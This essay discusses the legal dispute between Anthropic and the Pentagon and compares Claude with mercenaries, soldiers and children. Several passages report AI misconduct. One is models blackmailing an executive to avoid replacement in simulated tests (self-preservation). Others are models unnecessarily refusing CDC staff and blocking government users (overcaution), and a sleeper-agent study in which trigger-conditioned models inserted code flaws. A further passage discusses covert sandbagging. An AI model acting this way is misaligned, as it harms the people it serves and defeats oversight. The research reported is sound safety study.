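In August, Lin struck down one designation and blocked both Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it and had no real reason to fear sabotage. Under Secretary Emil Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March that they were "very close" to a deal, two days after describing the company as an unacceptable threat to national security.

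On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the majority found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, rather than because of its opinions on regulating AI. The two courts therefore disagreed about the government's motive and also applied different laws. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision a spectacular overreach, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

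The surviving designation bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and they had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects them to rehear it, because the full court has reversed three major rulings in the executive's favor since 2018.

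### Company, staff or model

Of the parties to this dispute, Anthropic most resembles a mercenary. It sells its services, sets terms, chooses among employers and can walk away. Amodei says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Lynch and Walsh described a mercenary of this kind, who wants to be paid but refuses some jobs.

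The comparison with private military contractors weakens once the model is in use. Blackwater's guards were still its employees when they fired in Nisour Square, whereas Anthropic hands over a model and the department runs it. Nobody disputed in Judge Lin's court that, after delivering a model, Anthropic cannot see what military users ask it, change it or shut it down.

A closer precedent is Britain's hiring of German soldiers in the American War of Independence. Britain paid their rulers, above all the Landgrave of Hesse-Kassel, for about 30,000 men, some of whom had not volunteered. Unlike Claude, which earns nothing and cannot leave, these soldiers earned wages, and several thousand deserted.

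Anthropic's staff can leave, and people who build these models have views about their use. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But the engineers who train a model do not choose targets and cannot see how soldiers use it.

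The model can refuse a request and a rifle cannot, so the model seems closer to a hired fighter. But a guard who refuses an order risks his wages and his job, while Claude loses nothing by refusing unless it has interests, which nobody has yet been able to establish. Its makers also trained it to refuse, so in many cases a refusal works like a term of sale set by the company.

Claude sometimes refuses requests that Anthropic would want it to accept. In 2025 an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic treated this as a fault and worked with its partners to fix it. Training had not settled how the model should respond to those requests, so it behaved more like an employee who had misunderstood the rules than like a clause in a contract.

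The two limits that started the dispute worked differently, because they were only written terms and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The dispute was therefore an ordinary one about a contractor's terms, except that Anthropic could not monitor its client, the Defense Department. Usually the client struggles to monitor the contractor, as the State Department did with Blackwater.

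### Relying on a force that someone else trained

Machiavelli distrusted mercenaries partly because a prince did not control their loyalty. Michael expressed the same worry about Claude in his four-page risk assessment. He warned that the department would be operating a "black box" with possible hidden biases, and that Anthropic might disable or change the model during a military operation.

The government later dropped the claim about interference during an operation and argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin found no evidence that it would, but it is technically possible. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The department tests each new Claude model before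 approving it, but a test can miss a fault that only a particular trigger brings out.

That danger exists with every supplier. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic in particular. But a company planning sabotage would have had little reason to draw attention to itself by arguing with the Pentagon over two contract clauses, just as Francesco Sforza did not warn Milan that he might change sides.

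A force can also fail its employer without betraying it. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026), a diary of the July hearing in California, records the government's worry about undisclosed guardrails that reflect the company's private view of morality. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion, raised the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). He noted in the opinion that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

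This is a good reason for an army to find out what a model will refuse before depending on it. It is a weaker reason to object to the two limits, because a commander can plan around a use that the contract rules out, but not around an unexpected refusal.

The department was also in much the same position as Venice with the Count of Carmagnola. In one meeting, Hegseth threatened both to expel Anthropic as a danger and to force it to keep supplying a model the military needed. Amodei called the threats contradictory. They are hard to reconcile as legal claims, but a state can easily depend on a supplier it distrusts, and its dependence gives it more reason to worry. Machiavelli's remedy was for a state to raise its own troops. The equivalent would be for the government to train its own model or obtain one it could retrain without the supplier's help.

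### Who should decide what is allowed

The government's main argument is that voters can remove a president and members of Congress, but not the head of an AI company. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that decisions about war must stay with officials accountable to the president and the public. The institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies, adds that a supplier's power to withhold or alter an important technology is an operational risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, making a similar claim about who holds military authority. The D.C. Circuit's majority agreed that the president and the defense secretary must balance the risks.

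Michael also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to telephone for permission whenever it wanted an exception to one of the limits. The call would have allowed a use that the contract otherwise forbade, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operations. Still, an exception that depends on a phone call is of little use in combat, because no commander would want to call a supplier in the middle of a battle.

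Amodei (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that no private company should have a role in operational decisions and that the company's two limits concerned broad kinds of use. He offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost until the military had replaced them. Anthropic knows more than its customers about how its models fail, which gives its warning about autonomous weapons some weight.

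A supplier that declines a job does not stop the government from doing it. In 2026 the Defense Department could buy elsewhere, and OpenAI announced a deal with it within hours of the break with Anthropic. The government's complaint would have been stronger if every leading company had kept the same two limits, because a few executives would then in effect have been setting national policy.

The democratic argument therefore shows that the department may refuse to buy on Anthropic's terms, as Amodei accepted from the start, but not that the government may punish a company for offering them. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, said the September ruling exposes American companies to such punishment.

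Improvements in models will also affect the company's reasons for the two limits differently. Doubt about models' reliability is a reason to wait, and it weakens as they become more reliable. The objection to mass surveillance does not depend on models making mistakes, since an accurate system would be better at surveillance.

### A pupil that can discuss the laws of war

The rule that a dog and a new handler must qualify again carries over to Claude fairly well. Anthropic cannot update a model the way a company updates ordinary software, so it has to train a new one, which the department and outside cloud providers test before soldiers use it. Anthropic also used feedback from government customers to build its military versions, according to *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, and Nathan Wood wanted handlers to have that kind of influence on training.

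Unlike a dog handler, a staff officer can ask Claude thousands of questions, such as when it would spare a hospital and what to do if fighters are firing from the roof. Claude will give detailed answers about warnings and proportionate force, which help an army find misunderstandings before they matter.

A model can state a rule correctly and still break it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave models from several companies control of email accounts in simulated offices and threatened to replace the models. Some models noted in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then blackmailed an executive. The situations were artificial and the models were older ones.

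A model also needs accurate facts to apply the rule. Tech Policy Press' *In Claude We Trust* attributes the targeting of an Iranian school next to a military base to out-of-date maps. It argues that Anthropic should explicitly require any use of Claude in war to comply with the laws of war, and that the model should call for up-to-date checks on a target before anyone recommends an attack. These checks are sensible because a language model working from a file has no other way to notice that a building has become a school.

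The comparison with children comes partly from Anthropic. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company, likened writing its guidance for Claude to raising a gifted child, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic unveils new constitution to guide Claude’s behaviour*. Like a child, the model was formed by others before it could judge what they were doing. Claude can now discuss its training, but that training has also shaped what it says about it. Claude also helps with its own training by writing examples and ranking possible answers.

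Lack of understanding is a better excuse for a child soldier than for a model that can explain the Geneva Conventions more fully than most adults, though it is uncertain whether the model understands them. That uncertainty makes little practical difference to who should answer for the model's advice, because an officer who orders an attack that Claude recommended is an adult with the authority to reject the recommendation and remains responsible.

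Anthropic does not claim to know whether Claude is a moral patient, but it considers the question serious enough to justify caution. If Claude is a moral patient, military work might harm it as such work harms a child.

### Whether the published rules cover military versions

Anthropic describes what it wants Claude to be in a document it calls a constitution. It published the 84-page document on 21 January 2026, five weeks before the blacklisting, according to a comment from the University of Oxford (2026). The document lists a few things Claude should never do and many considerations it should weigh. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger Zvi quotes a passage in which Anthropic asks Claude to act as a "transparent conscientious objector", which may decline a task but should not secretly do it badly. An open refusal is much safer for an army than deliberately poor work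 presented as a real attempt.

The constitution also compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and asks it to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, even at Anthropic's request. Anthropic is trying to give its model the kind of loyalty that kept troops from storming the Russian parliament in 1991.

It is unclear how much of this applies to the versions the military uses. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) covers the company's mainline, general-access models and acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it. Claude Gov is one such family, and Anthropic advertises that it refuses less often when users work with classified material. BISI's *Claude's New Constitution* also notes that military applications may use different training documents.

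The Oxford comment treats the dispute with the Pentagon, and the military's use of Claude for targeting in the war with Iran, as tests of the constitution, but both may have involved a model that follows partly different rules. Anthropic could publish which of the constitution's principles apply to its military models while keeping other details secret. Unless it does, outsiders cannot tell whether the comparison to a soldier who refuses to fire on protesters applies to the version that soldiers use.

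### Many copies, no body and no career

Unlike a dog, a child or a mercenary, a language model can easily work for both sides at once. While the Defense Department was using Claude, Anthropic was shutting down cyberattacks that, it said, the Chinese Communist Party had sponsored and that tried to misuse the same family of models. A mercenary who took money from two enemies would be a traitor, but a model can serve both simply because it has many customers. The company prevents this by checking who is using the service.

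Copies of a language model tend to refuse the same orders, whereas some soldiers may refuse an order that others obey. The copies' answers can differ, because the software chooses its words partly at random, but their tendencies are the same. If an army replaced many of its staff with one model, the company's training choices would largely determine whether an order met with any objection.

Because the model has no body, an enemy cannot capture or wound it, and a court cannot imprison it. It may run on a commercial cloud provider's computers. An enemy who wanted to stop it might have to bomb a data centre that also stores hospital records, so civilians could face the danger that a soldier would have faced.

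Unlike Machiavelli's captains, Claude has no career or reputation to protect and nothing to gain from the next contract. Anthropic has a reputation and gains from contracts, and Reuters reported that the company blamed the blacklisting for billions of dollars in lost business and for damage to its reputation before a planned sale of shares. A government can put pressure on the company in ways that would not work on the model.

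Anthropic can change how the next version of Claude behaves far more easily than the Lord's Resistance Army could change Dominic Ongwen. To remove a refusal, engineers can train a new version, test it and replace the old one. A state that wanted a model without a particular scruple would only need to persuade its maker, or find another company willing to build one.
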